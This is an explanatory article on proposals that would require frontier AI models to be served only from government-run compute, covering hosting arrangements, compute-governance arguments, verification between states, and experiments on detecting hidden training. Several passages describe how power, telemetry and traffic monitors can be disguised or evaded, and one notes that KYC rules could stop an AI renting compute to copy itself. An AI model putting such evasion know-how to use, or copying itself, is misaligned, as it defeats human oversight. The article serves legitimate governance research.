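# Mandatory Hosting of AI Models on Government Compute

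## What a hosting mandate would require

A hosting mandate is a legal rule that allows certain AI models to reach users only from computers run by the state. It would cover general-purpose systems, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and would matter most for the most capable ones, called frontier models. No country seems to have adopted such a rule in full. Supporters expect a state that runs the machines to notice misuse earlier, check developers' claims about their models, and stop a dangerous model quickly. Critics expect the state to read its citizens' conversations, and they point out that a fire in one building could take down every service that depends on it.

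An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable chips. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, the chips, servers and data centres used for this are called compute, and whoever operates the machines is the model's host. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can be a host, so others can host open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Few organisations can host the largest models. Frontier models run in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes. These data centres are so expensive that developers often rent space in them from a handful of cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though some developers own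 their data centres and host their models themselves.

This kind of mandate covers serving models to users. Unless the law said otherwise, a developer could still train on its own chips, keep a copy of the weights and use the model internally. The exception for internal use would be a gap, since a company's own staff are often the first people to use a new model.

### One request, from the user to the model and back

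Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks the company's claims assistant to summarise a medical report. The clerk is the user, and the insurer is the deployer, a business that builds a service on somebody else's model. The insurer relies on two other parties, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the model owner and the service provider in its paper on confidential inference. The service provider is the host.

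The question first reaches the insurer's own software. The insurer decides which employees may use the assistant, can keep a copy of everything they type, and can close the clerk's account. It has an access key, a secret string that identifies its account to the host, but no copy of the model.

The insurer's software then sends the question and the key to the host. Encryption protects both on the way, but the host ordinarily decrypts them on arrival. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) notes that messages to hosted models sit in the cloud as plain text, where they can be inspected or stored. According to *Security Model*, a technical guide from the Canadian developer Cohere, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory unless special hardware prevents it.

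Once the host has accepted the key, the question goes through filters and then to the model. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, screens both questions and answers for harmful content in real time. The developer owns the weights, but the host holds the working copy that the chips use to compute the answer. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, according to the company's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

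Contracts determine whether questions and answers are logged and who holds the logs, which need not be the company running the machines. OpenAI cannot read its models' traffic on Azure, but if Microsoft's systems flag possible abuse, they can set aside a sample of questions and answers for authorised Microsoft employees to read. Amazon's rules vary by model. AWS's *Data retention* states that for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Amazon shares questions and answers with Anthropic, for retention of up to 30 days. Customers who refuse this cannot use those models unless Amazon, in coordination with Anthropic, has approved an exemption for their account. Anthropic can therefore ordinarily read Fable 5 traffic on machines it does not run. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, any retained data stays with Amazon.

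Several parties can limit or cut off access to a model. The insurer can cut off the clerk, and Microsoft can throttle or suspend an insurer whose account shows signs of abuse. A host can take a model down for everyone it serves, and a developer may be able to withdraw it under the terms of its contract. None of these parties can stop a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

With confidential computing, a host can run a model without being able to read the model or the requests sent to it, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* explains. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form, and the host's hardware produces an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. A separate service releases the decryption key into a sealed part of the machine only after this attestation. The protection has limits, including one listed in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*,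 which is that it does not guard against malicious software that the model's own provider has put into the sealed part.

Under a hosting mandate, the state would hold the working copy of the weights, check access keys and be able to shut the machines down. The law would have to specify whether the state could also read users' requests. It could give officials access to every request, or it could require sealed machines that officials can switch off but cannot look into. With sealed machines, officials would have little to monitor besides accounts and traffic volumes. The law would also have to specify whether the developer still receives logs, as Anthropic now does from Amazon. Without those logs, the people who know a model best would no longer see how the public uses it.

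### Degrees of state involvement

States can get some of these powers without running any models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places the seizure of a company at the far end of a continuum and argues that custody, release authority, access controls and final decision rights matter more than formal ownership. Most arrangements fall into six degrees of state control.

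| Degree | What the state gains | Who holds weights, logs and keys | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Notices and documents | Developer and private host | Developer and private host |
| Testing before release | Access to the model for some weeks, sometimes a veto | Developer and private host | Developer and private host; the state can block release if it has a veto |
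| Resident inspectors | Daily sight of the developer's work | Developer and private host | Developer and private host, or the state by emergency order |
| Certified private cloud | Prescribed records, inspections, a say in who may host | Private host with a certificate | Private host, on the state's order |
| State-owned, contractor-run | The machines and the copy of the weights on them | The state on paper, the contractor's staff in practice | Contractor's staff, on the state's order |
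| Fully state-run | Everything on the path beyond the deployer | The state | The state |

Reporting laws require companies to hand over information they have, and nothing else. California's SB 53, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the first state law of its kind, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the reporting deadline is 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act and depends on the incident's severity in California. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies also notify the government before a frontier training run and report their large data centres.

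Testing before release gives officials temporary access to the model itself. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 lets companies voluntarily offer a model for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before its planned release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make this access compulsory but leave the release decision to the company, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The government may already be going further than the order's text. The advocacy group ARI (2026) writes that the administration is regularly preventing releases on criteria it has not specified.

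The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies as resident inspectors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The current American arrangement is weaker. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These auditors will work for the companies they audit. Under both arrangements, the weights, logs and keys stay where they were.

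Under certified private cloud, the state focuses on regulating the host rather than the developer. Private companies still run the data centres, but they must meet set standards, keep required records and cut off customers when the law requires it. The United States has a precedent in FedRAMP, its security programme for cloud services that government agencies use. Heim and colleagues mention that cloud companies handling arms-related data often choose an audit by a FedRAMP-certified organisation, even though the arms rules do not require a certificate. Certified private cloud is the strongest form of supervised private hosting and the closest alternative to a mandate.

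A hosting mandate would require the state to own the machines, though it need not staff them. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on the laboratory's classified network. The US government owns Los Alamos and a contractor runs it. Microsoft worked with OpenAI on the installation, and scientists from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. The weights of a private company's model are therefore already on state property. But OpenAI put them there voluntarily, and it kept selling its models to other customers from private data centres.

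In a fully state-run service, civil servants would operate the machines and hold the keys. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains why a government might want this for its own work. The government could run open-weight models on isolated machines and adapt them to classified data, and no company could withdraw them. But the state would have to hire people who can do what Amazon's engineers do.

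The degrees of hosting are ranked by how much custody the government has of a model, but more custody does not always mean more power to stop it. A government with a release veto can keep a model from the public without owning a data centre, whereas owning the Venado supercomputer gives a government no control over copies held elsewhere.

### Which models and which services

The narrowest mandate would cover only the government's own use. Ministries could use only AI models hosted on state machines, and private users would notice no change. This is close to a purchasing rule, and it protects state secrets more than the public.

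A broader version covers every model above some threshold, but the threshold is hard to choose. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act uses thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, which a regulator could later raise, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Compute is easy to count, but a count of training compute misses any capability a developer adds by using more compute for each answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests counting compute for both training and answering, with cloud companies tracking heavy inference, and concedes that this is more intrusive because the cloud company has to learn what its customers are doing. Warner's bill uses capability instead. A hosting mandate that did the same would need a testing regime first, because somebody must test a model before anybody knows which machines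 it may run on.

Open-weight models are a problem for any threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the argument that highly capable open-weight models make control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete, since the models can run almost anywhere. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that government controls built into chips could push AI use into an underground market, because people can already run sophisticated models on their own hardware. The same warning applies to a hosting mandate. To make its mandate effective, a state would have to forbid the publication of weights above the threshold and decide what to do about services hosted abroad.

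The widest mandate would cover every AI service open to the public. The state would then need enough compute for a whole country's daily use, and it would receive everyone's questions. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring each request affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

### Five claims that evidence could support or refute

The useful comparison is between a state host and a certified private host that must keep records, admit inspectors and obey shutdown orders, because almost any oversight looks good next to none. In that comparison, there are three claims for a mandate and two against it.

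- Monitoring: a state host detects dangerous use more often, or earlier, than a certified private host does.
- Verification: a state host can establish facts about a model that the developer cannot fake and that inspectors at a private host could not establish.
- Incident response: once a model has caused harm, a state host stops it sooner and more completely.
- Concentrated power: a state uses logs and off switches for purposes other than safety more often when it holds them itself than when it must go through a company.
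- Single point of failure: one fault or attack at a state host stops more services, for longer, than one at a private host.

State hosting would add the least to verification. Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud companies can probably already use billing and basic technical data to tell training from inference and measure how much compute each customer uses. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, they cannot check what data went into a model or whether a particular safety test took place. A state host would need the same access, and a law could also grant it to inspectors at a private host. The case for state ownership therefore has to rest on some other benefit, such as staff whom the developer cannot pressure.

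Concentrated power is harder to measure, because a state would hide the abuses that matter most. One sign is whether anyone outside the host can check its records. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) examines this problem for armed forces that depend on an AI provider. A record keeper can become the single source of truth, which nobody else can verify, and an enforcer can refuse a disputed command. In the paper, the state is vulnerable because it depends on its provider, but if the state were the host, courts, opposition parties and ordinary users would depend on it.

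A switch that stops a dangerous model everywhere at once helps with incident response, but it is also a single point of failure. An accident or an attacker could trigger it and disrupt the hospitals and tax offices that use the model. Private hosting already has some of this risk, since a few cloud companies handle most of the workload and intruders have broken into some of them.

### Why the evidence is indirect

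No country has a hosting mandate, so there is no before-and-after comparison to study. If a country did have one, it would probably differ from its neighbours in many other ways, and its government would control the records of how well the rule worked. The available evidence is about the separate parts of a mandate.

Theoretical work on compute governance can establish which powers a host has, but not how an actual ministry would use them. Technical experiments on monitoring and verification measure what a host could detect or prove under laboratory conditions. Their results usually hold whether the host is public or private, so a poor result counts against the mandate's benefits, while a good one helps private hosts equally. Existing rules in China and elsewhere show how states and companies operate under partial versions of a mandate, though the effects of the rules are hard to separate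 from those of the surrounding political system.

At least one incident directly tests whether a state needs to host a model in order to stop it. In June 2026, a US government intervention led to a temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5 while private companies were running the machines, an episode The Cairo Review discusses. This is a single case, however, and the developer cooperated. Fires and outages at state data centres provide real recovery times for assessing the claim that government hosting creates a single point of failure, but they mostly involved ordinary government computing and no frontier model. The longest record on concentrated power comes from states that controlled earlier strategic technologies. It covers decades, which no AI evidence can, but few of those technologies collected private questions from millions of people.

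## Arguments from compute governance

The reasoning behind a hosting mandate comes from compute governance, a branch of AI policy research on ways to control AI through chips and data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the full case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They rated the main ingredients of an AI model (compute, data, algorithms and skilled people) and the finished model on four properties that matter to a regulator.

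| | Can outsiders detect it? | Can its holder exclude others? | Can a regulator measure it? | Do few firms supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute scores high throughout because it is physical. According to Sastry and colleagues, a supercomputer with 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and a building that needs so much power also needs permits and a grid connection. Chips have measurable specifications, so a regulator can count them and estimate their computing capacity. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain. As of 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines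 that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Access to data and algorithms is much harder to restrict, because anybody can copy them almost for free once they are public. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Most of these arguments give little support to state ownership, since a government can find data centres, count chips and regulate the few firms that supply them without owning any chips. Excludability is the exception. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses the chips can always shut others out, most crudely by unplugging the network or the power. A government without the chips has to order somebody else to do this.

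A government that possesses the chips can also ration their use. A chip working on one request cannot work on another, so someone has to decide which goes first. Sastry and colleagues call this power allocation. They list it as one of three things compute can give a government, along with visibility into what people do with AI and enforcement of the rules. A private host under legal duties would still mostly sell its capacity to whoever pays. A state host would decide the order of requests itself, and could use that power to put hospitals ahead of advertisers or to favor its friends over its critics.

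The theory fits training better than inference, though, and a hosting mandate regulates inference. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate deployment, but they argue that this cannot prevent the worst harms without rules on development. Running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, which are easy to hide, but inference as a whole uses most of the chips. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference makes up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload, and Google estimated that inference used 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021. The widest mandate might therefore require the state to run most of the country's AI compute, and the state could still miss a single copy run by a criminal group.

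### What a state could add to a host's four jobs

Heim and colleagues describe four regulatory roles for a compute provider. As a securer it protects models from theft, as a record keeper it logs who uses how much compute, as a verifier it checks what customers claim, and as an enforcer it cuts off those who break the rules. They take the idea from banks and airlines. A private airline must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. They propose a kind of supervised private hosting, so their list is a good place to look for anything that only a state could do.

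On security, they judge that large cloud companies can stop opportunistic attackers but probably not patient, well-funded experts. A state could offer guarded sites, vetted staff and warnings from its own intelligence agencies. It could also give some of this help to a private host, or require higher standards by law, as the United States already does for data centres that hold health records or arms-related data. State ownership would not prevent security failures by customers, who usually look after their own accounts and employees while the host protects the building, hardware and network. A careless insurer, for example, can leak its access key no matter who runs the machines. And if one agency held every developer's weights on one system, a single break-in could expose them all.

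Private hosts already do most of the record keeping, because they need the data for billing. Heim and colleagues would have the host store the records and hand them over when the law required it or a court issued a warrant. A state host would save investigators some time after an incident, because they would not have to serve papers on a company or argue with its lawyers. But the warrant requirement offers protection because someone outside the government holds the records. To keep that protection under a mandate, the law would have to separate the agency that runs the machines from the agencies that want to read the logs, and keep them separate under pressure.

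The case for a state host is stronger when its role is verification. A developer can evade checks by splitting a job among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees the whole job. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that someone can combine the reports. A single state host would already have all the information about serving models, but not about training them, because developers could still do that elsewhere.

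Several of the biggest hosts also have a conflict of interest, because they develop AI themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do. When a company serves its own model from its own data centre, it is checking itself. Heim and colleagues propose extending the duties to internal use, so that a technology company could not escape them by claiming to have no customers. This closes the legal loophole, but the people doing the checking still work for the company. A state host would remove that conflict, which seems the strongest of the arguments from the four roles. Resident inspectors would also remove much of it, without the state having to buy any chips. The state would have a conflict of its own wherever the army or the police were using the models.

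The enforcement case for state hosting is narrower than it first appears. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, and cutting off a particular model as impossible unless the provider can see the customer's code or data. That second rating applies to companies that rent out machines, and the paper leaves aside services that come with a model already loaded. A host that loads the model itself knows which model it is running. Microsoft and Amazon already do this, so a state host would have no advantage here. State hosting would instead help by letting the government carry out a shutdown order itself, without relying on a private host that could misread the order, delay it or challenge it in court.

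Some of that friction is useful. Heim and colleagues think it crucial to keep verification and enforcement separate, since authorities may need to act on information from elsewhere, or may prefer a milder response than a shutdown. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends caution with any checking tool that can also enforce, and suggests requiring several parties to approve its use. A shutdown order to a private company already involves at least two parties, whereas a state hosting the models itself would need a law to create a second.

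### Knowing who the customer is

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies verify the identity of any customer who uses more than a set amount of compute, much as banks must identify clients before opening an account under Know Your Customer rules. The companies would calculate compute use from the chip-hours on the customer's bill, keep records, look for fraud, and report customers who match a high-risk profile that the government supplies. The US Department of Commerce would run the scheme and adjust the threshold as training became more efficient.

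Egan and Heim, writing about export controls, mainly argue that a seller cannot take back a chip or control its use once it has been shipped abroad, whereas a cloud company can end a rental at any time. They also point out that requiring a real legal entity behind every account could stop an AI system from renting machines for copies of itself.

The scheme was designed for training, and Egan and Heim leave large-scale inference out of scope. The scheme is harder to apply to a hosted model. *Beyond Training* explains that training involves a few large customers running long jobs, while inference involves large numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. In the insurance example, the host knows the insurer's key but not who the clerk is. It could demand the names of all the insurer's staff or trust the insurer to know them.

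A state has one advantage in checking identities, since it usually holds the population and company registers used to do so. But it can let private hosts query those registers without running the machines itself. The United States made a start on having private hosts check customers with Executive Order 14110, which required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. The order is no longer in force, so this lighter measure has had little testing.

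### Checks between rival states

Another argument for state control is that it could make international agreements easier to verify. If two rival powers agreed not to deploy models that fail certain safety tests, each would want proof that the other was complying. A government that runs the computers hosting its country's AI models may find it easier to open them to inspection than one that has to persuade several companies to allow it.

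Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they signed an agreement today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification is hard because a proper check requires the code, weights and data that a state most wants to keep secret. They propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, guard and inspect together.

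1. While a model trains or runs in the home country, the hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes what the data was without revealing it.
2. The country under inspection later sends the actual data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Machines there confirm that the data matches the earlier commitment, and then run the other side's tests on it. The tests can stay secret as well.
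4. Only the result leaves the building.

The commitments could come from the confidential-computing features of some existing AI chips, or from new devices that sit on the network cables and record all traffic in committed form. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such devices within months, though nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install them everywhere. With either approach, both sides would have to inspect the hardware and keep monitoring it.

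Until the technology is ready, people can do part of the checking, though how well is uncertain. Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of verification. Three depend on hardware: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary espionage. Baker and colleagues expect the human layers to need little preparation, and the hardware layers to remain possible to evade until research has advanced considerably. However, Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest on personnel alone, and Baker and colleagues concede that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

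These arguments support a national hosting mandate less than they first seem to. The neutral data centre only runs checks and serves no users, and both states own it because neither trusts a building that the other controls. A national state host would be controlled by one state, so the other would have the same reason to distrust it. A mandate would help foreign inspectors by giving them fewer sites to visit, but they might also find fewer whistleblowers if the staff were officials bound by secrecy laws. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspection stays possible. The US government did the opposite when it installed an OpenAI model at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory.

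*Beyond Training* gives a further reason for doubt. It rates how well twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on running models would hold up against different kinds of cheater. It rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are one author's informed judgements, and a second rater who repeated seven of them agreed exactly on five. If they are roughly right, moving models from companies to the state would make a country's AI harder for outsiders to check. A facility that several states ran together would avoid much of this problem. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as already verifiable, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to prove that nobody is misusing the shared property.

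### Running AI like a water company

Schneier and Sanders (2026) make the most direct recent proposal for public operation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, though their argument has little to do with safety monitoring. They suggest that the two companies may never earn enough to satisfy their investors, because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give similar models away. They argue that the US government should take over the companies if they fail on the stock market, because too many people depend on their products to let them disappear.

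Schneier and Sanders would then split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress. The computing side, which is the part relevant to hosting, would work like a public water or power utility, with local or regional ownership, nationwide service, and strict rules for balancing user charges against the cost of new infrastructure. They note that the United States already has national and state supercomputing centres, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories. They also expect a public owner to refuse advertising money and to train only on properly licensed data.

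Schneier and Sanders's essay has two gaps as an argument for a hosting mandate. Public ownership of two companies would not stop anyone else from hosting models, and Schneier and Sanders allow for private laboratories that survive and keep paying higher salaries. The joint AI "megaproject" that Sastry and colleagues list among the options for governments would not stop private hosting either. Schneier and Sanders also do not claim that a public utility would catch more misuse or stop a dangerous model faster. The benefits they claim are democratic control and fair access, which a state could pursue by offering a public service alongside private ones.

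Regional ownership is the one idea in the proposal that the safety arguments lack. A dozen regional utilities would be harder for one minister to misuse than a single national host, and a fire at one would leave the others running. But they would be worse at things a single state host does well, such as seeing all of a customer's activity and stopping a model everywhere with one order. The pay plan is also a weakness, because Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let unhappy employees leave, and the engineers who keep a frontier model running would be among the most likely to leave.

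### Open weights, foreign hosts and falling thresholds

A mandate cannot control open-weight models that people run themselves, and Schneier and Sanders say such models are only a few months behind those of the leading companies. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could also steal a closed model's weights and run them elsewhere, and that the thieves might be criminals or hostile states, who care little about legal penalties. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model slightly to remove its safety behaviour. *Beyond Training* finds that this retraining defeats the controls inside the model, while controls on the platform around it can survive.

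A mandate would therefore reach ordinary users much more reliably than dangerous ones. Most people, such as an insurance clerk, will use whatever service is convenient, and the state would see their requests. Someone who wants help writing a computer virus has a reason to take the trouble to run a private copy. That matters because, as Sastry and colleagues argue, some harms do not depend on the scale of use. One person with one copy could design something harmful that others then spread.

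Models hosted abroad would also escape the mandate. Heim and colleagues say that their much lighter scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. They also worry that it could make American cloud companies less attractive to foreign customers, including governments. State hosting would presumably deter these customers more, since a French ministry that hesitates to send its documents to an American company is unlikely to prefer sending them to the American government. The state would also have to block foreign services or accept that its citizens could reach them with a browser.

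A hosting law must also define which models it covers. Existing rules count floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications performed in a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them, and Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ for its reporting rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that developers' improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and at the fast end, in about seven months.

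The threshold can miss capable models in other ways. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute that went into its original training, and developers can also train a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. *Beyond Training* estimates that a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute per answer.

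A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would already miss some capable models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations than this to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a cut-off at 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended a cut-off of 10²⁵, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

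The word "most" in that statement leaves room for exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the strongest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶. A threshold at that level may therefore still catch the strongest models but miss those just below them, which may be capable enough to worry about.

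Lowering the compute threshold also has a drawback. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a threshold of 10²⁵ because it would burden smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. He puts the leading models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. His complaint concerns safety rules, which impose paperwork and tests on developers above the threshold, whereas a hosting mandate would stop a small developer above it from serving its own product.

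A hosting mandate would also cost the state money. Regulators can set a low threshold for a reporting rule and discard the information they do not need, but under a hosting mandate the state has to supply chips, staff and electricity for every model above the threshold. Lowering that threshold as efficiency improves would leave the state hosting more and more ordinary software, while keeping it fixed would let a growing number of capable models legally run on private machines.

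*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) discusses another possible yardstick, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as a basis for limits that companies would set themselves. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool, but it does not reflect what the model learns in the second stage, when reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. A law that used it to decide where a model may run would also require developers to disclose a figure they rarely share.

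## Experiments on what a host can see and verify

Whichever models a hosting law covered, the host would still have to find out which model was running on its machines and what people were doing with it. The host can measure the building's electricity use and network traffic, read the activity counters built into the chips, test which weights produced an answer, and read the requests and answers themselves. Researchers published experiments or designs for all four methods in 2025 and 2026.

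Most of these experiments were designed for international agreements, where an inspector distrusts whoever operates the machines. Under a hosting mandate the state is the operator, so a method for catching a dishonest operator is mainly a way for others to check the state. The state itself could use such methods at the sites a mandate leaves in private hands, especially those where developers train models.

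### The building: power and network traffic

When a large model is trained, thousands of chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive at random. Over longer periods, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training resembles a steady industrial load that runs near full power for days or months, while inference varies unpredictably.

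*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for the rhythm that AI training produces in power use. The rhythm drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, and hot or faulty chips slow down, so the detector uses a sonar method that tracks a tone as its pitch changes. In tests on five-minute stretches of simulated power readings, it found at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A meter that takes two readings a second was enough. Only one of eight disguises defeated the detector. In its strongest form, that disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute stretches, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally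 good model.

These figures come from a simulation in which Kimpson and colleagues chose how noisy inference would be. A real building may also contain other loads with a regular cycle, which would set off the detector. The results are a good reason to install meters and test them, but nobody yet knows the error rate in a working data centre.

A power meter is much worse at showing how much computation took place. The same three researchers explain why in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). An arithmetic operation has no fixed energy cost, because the cost depends on the number format, on where the data sits in memory and on the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. The largest amount of hidden work that a meter reading leaves open is

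H = [(a − b) × D + E] ÷ c

where D is the declared number of operations, a and b are the highest and lowest energy that one declared operation might take, E is the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and c is the lowest energy that a hidden operation might take. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time. On NVIDIA's A100 chips the worst case came to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in its declared number format, so the meter alone ruled out almost nothing. A schedule that the researchers designed to draw the expected amount of energy hid at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. For an inspector who could re-run the declared work under known conditions, and who had every other concession they considered, the limit fell to 0.059, or about 6 per cent. A law could give an inspector that kind of access. A state host would schedule the jobs itself and have little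 need of the meter.

A host could use network traffic to prevent hidden training as well as detect it. Text answers take up very little bandwidth, but chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves while limiting the group's outside connection so that it can serve text but not join a large training run. This would not require anyone to read code, and they think data centres could do it with minor changes to existing technology, provided that inspectors could visit and monitor the site.

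Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, go further and propose a device that would record all data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspector would receive only hashes, short fingerprints of the traffic that work like the commitments in the plan for a neutral data centre. The operator would later hand over the data behind a few randomly chosen hashes for checking in a protected facility. The device exists only as a design, and it would work only in a building where physical monitoring rules out any cable that bypasses it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

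The biggest gap in an inspector's legal right to logs is that a private host could leave things out, and such a device would fill that gap. A state host that controls its own gateway knows whether its log is complete, but a court or a foreign government would have to trust the state's claim and would want the same device on the state's cables.

### The machine: counters and current

NVIDIA's chips track their own power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Software can read these counters without slowing the chip down and without access to the weights or anybody's data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters once a second on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the largest data-centre ones. Of the 1,404 runs they recorded, 867 were training, 352 were inference and the rest were other work such as video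 rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. Their classifier told training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the non-training runs.

Rahman and Tajdari ran the experiment as a contest over five rounds. In each round they invented new ways to disguise training, retrained the classifier to catch them, and also tested it on disguises that were not in its training data. The classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, as all frontier training is. It did worst in the final round, when the evader could study its inner workings, and its accuracy on disguises outside its training data fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari compare this access to a developer stealing the regulator's software. A regulator would therefore want to keep its classifier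 secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the classifier is fair.

The identity of the host matters more for chip counters than for any other kind of measurement. A cloud company can rely on the counters it reads because customers who rent its chips cannot alter them, but an operator who controls all the software can report false values. An outside regulator inspecting a private data centre would need tamper-proof counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software, and Kimpson and colleagues write that these do not yet exist. A state that ran the machines itself could trust the counters today, but they mostly show whether a chip is training or serving, which a host that loads the models already knows.

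An inspector who brings a sensor does not have to rely on counters that may be false. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering seventeen open-weight models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then recorded 680 more traces of training disguised in four ways. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, although they were not in its training data. It detected the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

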